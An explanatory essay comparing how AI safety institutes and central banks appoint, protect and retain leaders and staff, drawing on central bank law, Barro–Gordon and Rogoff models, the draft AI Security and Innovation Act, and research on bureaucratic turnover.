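# Leadership tenure and staff continuity at AI safety institutes, compared with central banks

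## How central banks and AI safety institutes appoint leaders and staff

A central bank is the public body that manages a country's money, chiefly by setting the interest rate at which it deals with commercial banks. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United States, the euro area, Britain and Japan all give their central bankers fixed terms in law and limit the reasons for dismissing them. The US and UK governments founded their AI safety institutes in 2023, and the directors have no fixed terms. Both countries have since changed governments. Whether an institute keeps its promises after the people who made them have left could depend on its leader's legal position, its staff, or its money and political backing.

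### What each body does

A central bank lends to commercial banks and takes deposits from them. When it changes its rates, commercial banks change what they charge for mortgages and business loans, which eventually affects spending and prices. The central bank does not need their agreement. Under the *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) sets the key interest rates, with stable prices as its primary objective. The ECB can also require banks to hold minimum reserves and charge penalty interest to those that fall short. In Japan, a nine-member Policy Board sets rates by majority vote under the *Bank of Japan Act* (1997). In Britain, the Monetary Policy Committee sets them. According to the Bank of England, its members are the Governor, three Deputy Governors, the Bank's Chief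 Economist and four outsiders appointed by the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister. The Chief Economist belongs to the Bank's professional staff, so at least one staff member votes on policy.

The US institute sits inside the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was called CAISSI by the autumn of 2026. It is a research unit that reports directly to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement laboratory, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the unit the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and President Trump's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks. Leading companies voluntarily let it evaluate their most capable models before release, and the standards it helps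 develop are also voluntary. The UK institute began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its purpose, according to the UK government's *Interim Director* page, is to understand and mitigate the security risks of AI.

Neither institute can order a company to do anything, including share a model, delay a release or fix a flaw. An institute relies on companies' goodwill for access to models, and has much less to test if they stop talking to it. A central banker, by contrast, can set the interest rate even if every commercial bank dislikes them. The law protects a central bank's power to decide, whereas an institute mostly has its way of working and that goodwill to protect.

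### Durability and the five commitments

A commitment is a practice that an institute has promised to maintain. Durability is how well the institute still keeps its commitments after a change of government, minister or director. An institute can keep its building, budget and most of its staff and still drop half of what it promised, so its survival is poor evidence of durability. A new name is also poor evidence that an institute has dropped its commitments. Durability doesn't measure quality, since a bad practice can last as long as a good one.

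Five commitments matter here, and an institute can keep some while dropping others.

1. Testing models. The US institute's Frontier Assessment team works with AI companies to evaluate models before release. If that work stopped, or if the team saw new models only when the public did, the commitment would have weakened even with the team still in place.
2. Publishing results. An institute measures how well a model breaks into computer networks, then puts the scores and the method where anyone can read them. A private briefing for ministers does not count, however thorough. The US institute's staff write for both audiences: peer-reviewed papers for outsiders, and briefings and memos for officials.
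3. Reaching findings free of political or company direction. Suppose a test shows that a domestic company's model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, and the minister or the company wants that paragraph out. The commitment holds if the paragraph stays in. Outsiders will find this one the hardest to check, because a paragraph that staff deleted under pressure looks the same as one that nobody wrote.
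4. Cooperating with foreign institutes. For example, the US and UK institutes could test the same unreleased model and compare what they found. Sending people to an international standards meeting is also cooperation, but of a thinner kind.
5. Covering a stated range of risks. In September 2026 the US institute had separate teams for cyber risks, for chemical and biological risks and for the security of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). If it closed the chemical and biological team and kept the others, it would still be testing models. It would no longer be covering what it had said it would cover.

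Central bank law has a direct counterpart to the third commitment. Under the ECB's statute, members of its decision-making bodies may not seek or take instructions from any government, and governments agree not to try to influence them. NIST's description of the US institute includes no similar rule. It says the Commerce Secretary designated the unit as industry's contact point, which is an instruction from a minister about whom to work with.

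### Who appoints the leaders, and who can remove them

The table sets out the formal rules. The rules for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, come from section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act. The Bank of England's rules are in the amended Bank of England Act 1998, and those for the ECB and the Bank of Japan are in the two laws already named.

| Office | Who appoints | Term | Renewal | Removal |
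|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve governor | President, with the Senate's consent | 14 years, staggered | Not after a full term | By the President, "for cause" |
| US Federal Reserve chair | President, from among the governors, with the Senate's consent | 4 years | Section 10 sets no limit | Section 10 has no separate rule for the chair; "for cause" as a governor |
| ECB executive board member | European Council (the EU's national leaders), by qualified majority | 8 years | No | By the EU Court of Justice, for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job; only the ECB's Governing Council or executive board can apply |
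| Bank of England governor | The Crown | 8 years | No | By the Bank, with the Chancellor's consent, for over three months' unapproved absence from board meetings, for bankruptcy or a similar arrangement with creditors, or for being unable or unfit to do the job |
| Bank of Japan governor | Cabinet, with the consent of both houses of parliament | 5 years | Yes | By the Cabinet, for bankruptcy, punishment under the Bank of Japan Act, a prison sentence, or incapacity that the Policy Board has confirmed |
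| Head of the US institute | NIST's description names no appointer; the unit reports to the NIST Director | None stated | None stated | No grounds stated |
| Head of the UK institute | The government's page names no appointer | None stated | None stated | No grounds stated |

Leaders' protection depends on who must agree to a dismissal as well as on the length of the term. In the euro area, a government cannot start the removal of an ECB executive board member, because only the ECB's own bodies can take the case to court. National central bank governors, who also sit on the Governing Council, have a minimum term of five years and can challenge a dismissal before the same court. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Chancellor must both consent to a dismissal. Japan allows dismissal only on a closed list of grounds, with one exception. If the Cabinet appoints a governor while parliament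 is not sitting and parliament later refuses its approval, the Cabinet must dismiss that governor at once. Japanese law also lets the finance minister or a delegate attend rate-setting meetings and ask for a vote to be postponed until the next meeting, though the Board decides whether to agree.

The Federal Reserve combines the longest term in the table with the vaguest ground for removal. Section 10 allows removal "for cause" but doesn't define the phrase. In June 2026, five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices partly defined it in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The case arose when President Trump tried to dismiss a governor, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the government had argued that cause covers any concern a President has about a governor's conduct, ability,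 fitness or competence. The Court found this too lenient and Cook's definition, which amounted to inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance or ineligibility, too strict. It settled on a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it bears on the governor's duties. A governor must also get notice, some explanation of the evidence and a chance to answer before any dismissal takes effect. Cook's case was still unresolved in November 2026, when she declined to appear before an administration committee considering her dismissal, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

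Staggered terms also limit how quickly a President can change the Federal Reserve's board. The board has seven seats with fourteen-year terms, and no more than one term may expire in any two-year period. A President who waited for terms to run out would fill about two seats in four years and need roughly eight years to appoint a majority. Early resignations speed this up, although a replacement serves only the rest of the predecessor's term. Governors also have a small incentive to stay, because those who leave early may not work for a member bank (a commercial bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System) for two years, while those who complete a full term may do so immediately.

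The blank cells for the institutes matter most when a minister wants to make changes quickly. Changing the Bank of England governor's term took an Act of Parliament. According to the Bank's account of its charter, the Financial Services Act 2012 replaced a maximum of two five-year terms with a single eight-year term. But the US government needed only an announcement to change its institute's name and role. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee in June of that year that Secretary Lutnick, under the President's direction, had announced plans to turn the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which would stay inside NIST.

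Replacing the head can be just as quick. When director Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months, NIST Director Arvind Raman became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The Senate had confirmed Raman on 18 May, but for a different job, according to WBIW's *Raman confirmed as U.S. undersecretary of commerce for standards and technology* (2026). NIST (2026) announced him as its eighteenth director in July.

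Congress could set a term for the head of the US institute, as it has for Federal Reserve governors, but its power to protect that person from removal is much more doubtful. On the same day as *Cook*, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and held that the President must be able to dismiss the leaders of executive agencies at will. The Congressional Research Service reads the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far, and the Court based that exception on the history of the early national banks, which has no parallel in AI testing. The head of a unit inside NIST may well rank too low for *Slaughter* to apply directly, since that person answers to another official. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the decision does not directly address such "inferior officers", but that the government could use it to argue that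 they, too, are removable at will.

### The kinds of staff

Central banks have unusual freedom over their employees. The Federal Reserve's board sets its staff's pay, leave and conditions, and funds them by charging the regional Reserve Banks rather than through Congress's annual budget. At the Bank of Japan, the governor appoints employees and the Policy Board sets their number. Staff at the US AI safety institute, by contrast, work for a unit of a government department, and their position depends on that department's budget and on general federal employment rules.

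Five descriptions of staff come up repeatedly.

Career staff are permanent officials who stay when governments change. In the United States, civil service law limits the reasons for dismissing them, although Jones Day thinks *Slaughter* could also be used to challenge those limits.

Someone on a fixed-term contract leaves on a known date unless the employer renews it, so a government that wants that person gone can let the contract expire without having to give a reason.

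A secondee is on loan from another employer for a limited time, and both sides expect the person to go back. A company engineer or an intelligence officer on loan to an institute would be a secondee.

A former company employee has resigned from an AI company and has no job there to return to, though they may hope to be rehired. People often confuse former employees with secondees, who already know they will return to their company.

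A probationary employee is a US federal employee in the first year or two of a post. The government can dismiss these employees more easily than others.

These descriptions overlap, because "former company employee" describes where a person came from and the other four describe their terms of employment. A researcher who leaves an AI company for a permanent post at the US institute is, when they start, a former company employee, on probation, and on the way to becoming career staff. Not all recruits come from industry. Adam Beaumont, the UK institute's interim director in early 2026, had been Chief AI Officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

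### Why a new federal body is almost all on probation

Probation lets an agency dismiss a bad hire before full job protection begins. In an old agency, few staff are on probation at any one time. If the agency replaces a tenth of its staff each year, about a tenth are on probation when the period lasts one year, and closer to a fifth when it lasts two.

If a new office opened eighteen months ago and probation lasts two years, everyone it hired from outside government is still on probation, however senior or skilled. An experienced official promoted into the office from another agency may be on probation again, because probationary employees typically include people who were recently promoted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025).

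The Biden administration launched the US institute in 2023, so it was still young when the new administration was preparing, in February 2025, to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees across NIST. According to Bloomberg Government, two other young NIST offices could have lost most of their staff: almost three-fifths of those handling $39 billion in semiconductor manufacturing incentives, and two-thirds of those responsible for $11 billion of semiconductor research and development. Such a cut falls unevenly because a rule about individual newcomers can remove most of a young office's staff at once, without anyone having to find fault with any of them.

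## The case for giving leaders fixed, protected terms

A minister who dislikes a young institute's work can dismiss most of its staff while they are on probation. One answer is for Parliament or Congress to give the director a term longer than the government's own, which ministers can end early only for misconduct or incapacity. The director can then decide what to test and publish without pleasing whoever won the last election. Economists worked out the reasoning for central banks between 1977 and 1985. It applies even to sensible, honest ministers, because a government that makes a sincere promise can have good reason to break it later.

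### Why sincere promises fail

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in 1977. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan today but will no longer be the best when the time comes to carry it out. One of their examples was a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. But if people build anyway, the sensible course is to protect their houses. People expect this, so they build, and the government pays for the dam.

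Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in 1983. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) summarises their result: governments promise low inflation, then break that promise because a boom wins votes. The public expects this, so inflation rises without a boom.

A small model shows how. Suppose the government wants to make this loss as small as possible:

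½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

Here π is inflation in per cent, y is how far output is above its normal level, and k is how far above normal the government would like it to be. The weight λ is how much the government cares about output compared with inflation. Output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected, so y = π − expected π. This is because workers and firms agree wages in advance, and if prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to prices and firms hire more.

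The problem comes from the order of events. The government makes its promise, workers and firms sign wage contracts, and only then does the government choose inflation. Expectations are fixed by then, so each extra point of inflation raises output by a point. The government raises inflation until the harm from a little more inflation, π, equals the gain from a little more output, λ(k − y). But workers and firms can work this out before they sign, so they expect exactly the inflation they will get. Because inflation doesn't surprise them, y is zero and inflation is λk.

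With λ = 0.5 and k = 4, inflation is 2 per cent and output is no higher than normal. The table gives the government's loss in this case and five others, always using the government's own λ of 0.5.

| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero and the government keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
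| People believe it and the government breaks it | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| People expect the government to break it, and it does | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6.00 |
| People expect the government to break it, and it keeps it | 2 | 0 | −2 | 9.00 |
| A governor with λ = 0.1 decides | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.08 |
| The government dismisses that governor once wages are set | 0.4 | 1.47 | 1.07 | 3.23 |

The government would be better off if it could commit to zero inflation, since its loss would be 4 instead of 6. A promise isn't enough, because if people believed it, the government could cut its loss to 2.67 by breaking it. If people expect 2 per cent and the government delivers zero anyway, the result is a recession and a loss of 9.

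### A governor whom the government cannot dismiss

Kenneth Rogoff's remedy, published in 1985, was to hand the decision to a "conservative central banker", someone who cares less about output than the government does. If the governor's weight on output, λ, is 0.1, inflation is 0.1 × 4, or 0.4 per cent. Appointing this governor reduces the government's loss from 6 to 4.08, measured by the government's own standards.

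Suppose the government can dismiss the governor at will. Once people have signed contracts expecting 0.4 per cent inflation, the government can install someone who shares its own λ. Inflation then rises to 1.47 per cent, and the loss falls from 4.08 to 3.23. The government may not even have to dismiss anyone, since a governor who wants to keep the job can deliver the 1.47 per cent unprompted. Wage-setters anticipate this and go back to expecting 2 per cent, so appointing a conservative governor has no effect.

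Protection from removal doesn't have to be absolute to prevent this. The government gains 0.85 by removing the governor (4.08 minus 3.23), so protection works if the court cases, delay and embarrassment caused by a dismissal would outweigh that gain. Whether real laws make dismissal that difficult is a separate question. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, by Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, scores what the law said and also counts how often governors actually changed.

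Some recent evidence fits the last row of the table. Bolhuis and colleagues studied 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024, and identified those that were politically motivated, meaning that the government wanted a different policy or a more loyal person. After such a change was announced, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster, so governments got the boom that had tempted them. Long-term inflation expectations rose by about one percentage point more than in comparison cases over two years when the new governor held unorthodox views, but did not move when the new governor was orthodox.

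That last finding suggests a limit to fixed terms, which protect whoever holds the post. A governor with a λ of 0.5, whose policy produces 2 per cent inflation, would get the same legal protection as one whose policy produces 0.4 per cent.

In Rogoff's own model, the best governor is stricter on inflation than the government but still gives some weight to jobs. That model includes shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, and a governor who cared only about inflation would respond to them with needless recessions. The simplified model above leaves out these shocks, so its best λ is zero.

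### Staggered terms and the best length

When a single leader serves a long term, which presidents can change policy depends largely on luck. If the term is fourteen years and presidencies last four, about two presidents in seven will get to fill the post and can change the whole policy at once, while the rest can't change it at all.

The Federal Reserve staggers its governors' terms so that two of the seven seats expire during each four-year presidency, which makes a president's influence depend less on luck. The average influence is still two-sevenths, but every president gets that share instead of a few getting full control. Suppose all seven governors have a λ of 0.1 and a new president replaces two of them with governors whose λ is 0.5. If the board decides by majority vote, the five remaining governors outvote the new ones, and inflation stays at 0.4 per cent.

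If board terms are evenly staggered, a president serving four years fills a share of the board equal to four divided by the term length in years, regardless of the number of seats. To keep that share below half, terms must be longer than eight years.

In *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths*, Waller and Walsh (1996) weigh a benefit of long terms, fewer electoral surprises, against a drawback. Suppose two parties have equal chances of winning an election, and one would appoint a governor with a λ of 0.5 and the other a governor with a λ of 0.1. Wage-setters have to sign contracts before they know the winner, so in the model above they would expect about 1.1 per cent inflation. If the first party wins, inflation is 1.7 per cent and output is 0.6 per cent above normal. If the second wins, inflation is 0.5 per cent and output is 0.6 per cent below normal. When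 the sitting governor's term runs past the election, everyone knows who will be setting rates, so neither swing happens.

Long terms are a drawback when society's preferences change permanently. After a long slump, for example, a country may come to care more about jobs, and a governor chosen under the old view could have ten years left to serve. Waller and Walsh conclude that the best term is longer when the central banker is conservative. A later comment, also titled *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths*, objects that they take the governor's conservatism as given, although whoever designs the system can choose the governor and the term together. It finds that with an inflation target or a performance contract, the best governor is no more conservative than society, however long the term.

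Long terms seem less suitable for an AI safety institute than for a central bank. A director appointed in 2023 for fourteen years would still be choosing what to test in 2037. Even eight years is a long time in a field where the models, and the dangers worth testing for, change within months. With a shorter term, say six years, the post would fall vacant under two presidents in three. An institute with a single director can't stagger terms, so it would have to choose between a leader who may be out of date and one whom most presidents get to pick. A board with central-bank-style terms could ease this problem, but neither the US nor the UK government has given its institute one.

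### From inflation to test results

A promise to test AI models and publish the results, like a promise of low inflation, is easy for a minister to make at the start but tempting to break later. After the institute opens, companies hand over unreleased models, foreign institutes share their methods, and the public starts to trust the reports. The temptation comes when a test shows that a favoured company's model helps people make weapons, or that a system the minister praised last month is easy to hijack. By then everyone else has already acted on the promise, and withholding one report seems to do the minister little harm.

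Suppose that two in every ten models have a serious flaw, that the institute finds every flaw, and that a minister can have the bad news deleted. All ten reports come out clean. A reader who knows about the deletions learns nothing from a clean report, because the model's chance of being sound is still eight in ten, as it was before testing. The minister has fooled nobody, and the makers of the eight sound models have lost the chance to prove that their models are sound. Similarly, a government that the public expects to inflate the economy can end up with 2 per cent inflation and no boom. On this view, a director whom ministers can't dismiss is useful to the ministers themselves, because people can believe good news from the institute.

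Rogoff's warning about fanatics also applies to safety institutes. A director who cared only about publishing might publish the details that make a dangerous capability easy to copy. The right director is more willing to publish than a minister would be, but still withholds some information.

The analogy with central banks is weaker partly because the director of an AI safety institute has no policy tool comparable to interest rates. A protected term protects a governor's decisions on rates, but it protects only a director's reports. It can't make companies act on those reports or keep giving the institute access to their models.

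The second weakness is that an institute's director has no numerical target. Statisticians publish inflation every month, and anyone can compare it with the central bank's target. Some economists have even proposed paying or penalising central bankers by results. In the Barro–Gordon model, according to *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, the best penalty rises linearly with inflation. In the example above, a penalty of 2 for each point of inflation would bring inflation down to zero, even with a governor whose λ was 0.5. Nobody could write such a contract for an institute's director. Paying by the number of reports would reward padding, and outsiders can't count the findings withheld, which are what the contract should penalise.

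If nobody can see whether a director is doing the job, that weakens the case for protection as well as for contracts. The power to dismiss is then one of the few checks left, and a fixed term takes much of it away. It would protect a lazy director, or one hoping for a job at an AI company, as much as a brave one. An institute could partly reduce this problem by naming every model it has tested when the model is released, before anyone decides whether to publish the findings. Outsiders could then at least notice when a report is missing.

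Supporters of fixed terms can still argue, with good reason, that a director without a policy lever needs protection to publish findings a minister wants withheld. Without it, the minister can block publication with a phone call that the public never hears about. If the director has a protected term, the minister must overrule the decision on the record, start a formal removal, or apply slower pressure, such as through the budget. Journalists and legislators are more likely to notice any of these than a private call.

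Protecting a director's term works only if the director decides whether to publish. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House had no plans to release its framework for vetting advanced models before launch, and was sharing the details only with a select group of companies. The White House kept that decision for itself, so a protected term for the institute's director would not have changed it.

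Fixed, protected terms therefore help most with two of the five commitments, publishing results and reaching findings without being told what to conclude. They help less with testing, which needs the companies' cooperation. They could even harm coverage of the range of risks by keeping an outdated list of risks in place.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Members of Congress had an opportunity to propose such a term in 2026 through the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. The bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would write the US institute into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST. It reached the House on 18 June and cleared the science committee on 25 June, according to FYI's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The committee worked from a replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature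 of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

Under that text, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the director, acting through an under secretary, within three months of the Act becoming law. The director must have suitable experience. The text does not set a fixed term, list grounds for removal or require a Senate vote. By default in US law, whoever appoints an official can usually remove them too, so the Secretary could probably remove the director.

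Publication is optional, since the director "may" make an evaluation public "as the Director determines appropriate". This clause would be fairly strong if the director had a protected term, because it gives the choice to the director and not to the Secretary. A director whom the Secretary can replace has much less freedom to use it. An earlier draft, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), also left evaluations to the director's discretion, but it required the center to publish its standards, guidelines and best practices. The substitute dropped that requirement and added a rule that the center's publications go through the same internal review as those of NIST's laboratories. This rule might make political editing harder, although the director decides how far it is practicable.

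Companies get firmer protection than the director does. The center may not publish information that a company has provided unless the company agrees, and no government body in the United States may use that information to regulate the company's related activity. It is unclear from the text whether these restrictions cover scores that the center's own staff measure on a company's model. If they do, a company could block publication of findings that embarrass it, and a longer term for the director would not prevent this.

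The Secretary may hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual federal rules on appointment and pay, at salaries up to the Vice President's. The bill doesn't specify how long they should stay. Obernolte proposed letting the center hire as many experts as its work required, but withdrew the amendment, according to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*.

The bill covers the other commitments unevenly. It requires the director to evaluate models from the United States and from foreign adversaries, but American companies take part voluntarily. It allows the director to work with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries. The risks to evaluate include cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the committee added trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. The bill has no rule like the one that bars the European Central Bank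 from taking instructions from governments.

The whole section lapses five years after it becomes law, which is shorter than a single term at the European Central Bank or the Bank of England. An administration that disliked the center could wait for the law to expire, and supporters would need a new Act to extend it. The Commerce Department could presumably keep the center running afterwards without a statute, as it does now, but the Secretary would again be free to reshape it by announcement.

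The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0, but no vote by the full House had been reported by early December 2026. The bill will die if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. In September, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats had asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards. The same committee approved a similar bill, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), on 11 September 2024, but it went no further.

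## The case for relying on long-serving technical staff

Congress may never give the US institute's director a protected term, and even a protected director can't run the tests alone. On a second view, commitments last because of the people who carry out the work. Engineers who have always tested models before release and compared notes with colleagues abroad will keep doing so under a new director unless someone tells them to stop. The practice therefore continues under a minister who has no opinion about it, and a minister who wants to end it has to notice it first and then give an order.

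Central banks have long had this kind of continuity. From 1987 to 2018, while six presidents held office, three economists in succession ran the Federal Reserve division that prepares the staff's economic forecast: Michael Prell, David Stockton and David Wilcox. Donald Kohn joined the Federal Reserve system as an economist in 1970 and retired as vice chair of its board forty years later. These people reached senior posts, and the typical economist or bank examiner may well leave much sooner. But no AI safety institute has existed long enough for its staff to have had careers this long there.

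### How staff keep a practice going

Much of the skill in testing a model never appears in the written report. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt. Testers who allow one attempt per task will record a success rate of about 10 per cent, while those who allow ten will record about 65 per cent. A careful report gives the number of attempts, but it probably leaves out dozens of smaller choices, such as which error messages count as a failure by the model and which as a fault in the testing software. A new team working from the report could easily get a lower score and conclude that this year's model is less dangerous than last year's.

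Experienced testers are also hard to replace. NIST advertised a post evaluating biological AI models under hiring rules for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) cites a former White House technology official's warning that much higher pay draws experts to private laboratories. Staff can pass on unwritten knowledge only if they overlap with their successors. When NIST updated the careers page at the end of September 2026, none of the institute's six teams was hiring, so existing staff had few newcomers to teach.

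Knowledge of how to test AI models goes out of date faster than a central banker's expertise. An economist who learned in 1990 how statisticians revise the employment figures could still use that knowledge in 2010, but a technique for getting the best performance from a 2024 model may be useless on a 2026 one. Probably only a general sense of how tests can give misleading results lasts.

Long service also builds trust with companies. Bank supervision is a closer model than setting interest rates, because supervisors examine private firms' confidential papers. An examiner who returns to a bank every year learns which loans its managers avoid discussing, and the managers learn whether the examiner can keep a secret. The institutes need this trust more than bank supervisors do, because supervisors can demand documents and the institutes can't demand anything. The US institute has a team that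 manages its agreements with AI companies, but no agreement can make an engineer mention an odd result over the phone. Long acquaintance can also make examiners too fond of the firms they examine, so bank supervisors often move examiners between banks every few years.

Professional norms give staff a reason to resist pressure over findings. Federal Reserve staff write their own forecast for each rate-setting meeting, which the Federal Reserve publishes about five years later. An economist who adjusted a forecast to please the chair would risk embarrassment when other economists read it. An AI safety institute could copy this by promising to release its internal test reports after a fixed delay. Newcomers mostly learn professional norms from colleagues, so an office that loses most of its staff at once may lose the norms too.

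Finally, ministers need information that only the staff can supply. At a central bank, this need is regular. The Federal Reserve's rate-setters, for example, meet eight times a year and want a forecast each time. Ministers don't have to make decisions about AI on a schedule. A minister who is worried about a new model will ask the institute what the model can do, and will hesitate to lose the staff who know. But a minister who doesn't want to hear the answer need not ask, and one who distrusts the staff can turn to the companies or the intelligence agencies.

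These mechanisms protect testing better than they protect the other four commitments. Staff can keep a test running and refuse to change a score, but they can't publish a report, sign an agreement with a foreign institute or reopen a closed team without their superiors' permission.

### Why officials become experts

Officials have to learn the job before their knowledge can protect anything. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why officials would make that effort. Much of the knowledge that makes them useful, such as how their agency keeps its records, is worth far less in any other job, so they benefit from their early effort only if they stay and can use what they have learned.

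Suppose that learning to run an institute's tests well takes an official 4 units of effort and then brings a benefit worth 1 unit for each year in the post. If the chance of staying from one year to the next is p, the official gets the first year's benefit for certain, the second with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. The expected total is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p). This is 10 units at p = 0.9, well above the effort required, but only 2 at p = 0.5, where a sensible official won't make the effort. The break-even point is p = 0.75.

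The timing of the danger matters too. Suppose p is 0.9 in most years but 0.5 at the end of every fourth year, when a new president may take office. An official who joins at the start of a presidency can expect a yield of about 5.4, so learning is still worthwhile, but one who joins for the final year can expect only about 3.7. The US institute did much of its first hiring in the last year of the Biden presidency.

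A secure job isn't enough by itself. If superiors ignore half of an official's findings, and the official wants them to have an effect, the yield might fall to 0.5 a year. Even at p = 0.9, the total is then only 5, and the break-even chance of staying rises to 0.875.

Gailmard and Patty's model has two periods and two kinds of official: "zealots", who care about policy, and "slackers", who care only about pay. Pay is better outside government, so slackers leave after the first period and never learn the job. Zealots will learn it and stay if the legislature rewards expertise with more discretion, meaning a wider range of policies to choose from, which makes up for the lower pay. In the model, officials develop expertise only when they have both job security and discretion.

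Two results bear on AI safety institutes. Experts are more likely to stay when the government pays better. Each zealot is less likely to stay when zealots are common, because their replacement will probably be like-minded. If most applicants to an institute care about AI risk, a tester can leave for a company job without feeling guilty.

Gailmard and Patty's model fits the institutes imperfectly because AI companies pay well for skill in testing AI systems. The model requires only that part of an official's expertise lose its value outside government, and knowledge of an institute's procedures and of classified threat information probably meets that condition. But Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in a related model of pay and promotion, find that agencies need quite different personnel policies when private employers value what officials learn. Long careers may then be the wrong goal,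 and some people would rather bring in company researchers for short tours.

Politicians sometimes want experts even when nobody has job protection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* gives the example of the Steamboat Inspection Service in the era when American parties gave government jobs to their supporters. Politicians filled the Post Office with loyalists but assumed that an expert should lead the steamboat inspectors. One reason may be that boiler explosions were hard to hide. A careless AI test might go unnoticed for years, so ministers have less reason to insist on a good tester.

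### How agencies earn autonomy

Gailmard and Patty describe politicians choosing to give officials discretion. Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) explains how some agencies won more freedom than politicians had meant to give them. Carpenter compares three US departments between 1862 and 1928. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture came to shape policy themselves, while the Interior Department largely failed to. The successful departments had bureau chiefs who stayed for many years, became very good at their work and won supporters in both parties and many parts of the country. Once enough different groups trusted a bureau, politicians found it politically risky to overrule.

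Harvey Wiley's career shows how testing can build that kind of reputation. Wiley became the Department of Agriculture's chief chemist in the early 1880s and stayed until 1912. From 1902 his bureau fed common preservatives to healthy volunteers and published the results. The tests got enthusiastic newspaper coverage, and women's clubs and state food chemists joined the campaign for a law. In 1906, when Wiley had been chief chemist for more than twenty years, Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act, which gave his bureau the job of examining products.

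On the same careers page, the US institute claims a reputation for technical excellence. Even if the claim is true, Carpenter's argument depends on who holds that opinion and whether they would publicly defend the institute. Its closest partners are AI companies and national security agencies. Companies may well defend a competent tester that helps them find flaws before release, but they are unlikely to defend its right to publish those flaws. Wiley had public support, partly because his bureau published its results.

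### What happens when staff leave, or stay under leaders they oppose

The best evidence on mass departures comes from Brazilian schools. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022) compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Because so few votes decided these elections, the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Where a new party took over, it brought in new managers and ordinary staff across several public services. In their companion paper, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher after a change of party, and the hiring came within months.

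Test scores in town-run schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Local schools outside the town's control showed no fall, so a general shock to the town is an unlikely explanation. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with only minor differences.

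A new mayor may also change budgets and priorities, so staff departures may not explain the whole fall. In slides on the study, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2018) weigh the loss of knowledge about an organisation against the benefit of removing entrenched officials. In these schools the harm seems to have been larger than the benefit. The damage may also start before the new government arrives. *Turnover* (Toral, 2024) argues that governments that have lost an election reshuffle staff before leaving office.

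American career officials have mostly stayed in their jobs. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees changed with the president's party, but they found no such cycle in the career civil service. As a result, a sizeable share of officials were always working for leaders whose politics differed from their own.

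Officials serving under a president they opposed did slightly worse work. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021) followed procurement officers, who oversee government contracts, through changes of president, so they could compare the same officer under a friendly president and an opposed one. In the working-paper version, they report that cost overruns were 8 per cent larger than average when the officer and president were on opposite sides. If contracts ran $100,000 over budget on average, a misaligned officer's would run about $108,000 over. The evidence is consistent with a loss of morale. An institute's testers might likewise keep running the standard tests under a director they oppose, but put less effort into finding what those tests miss.

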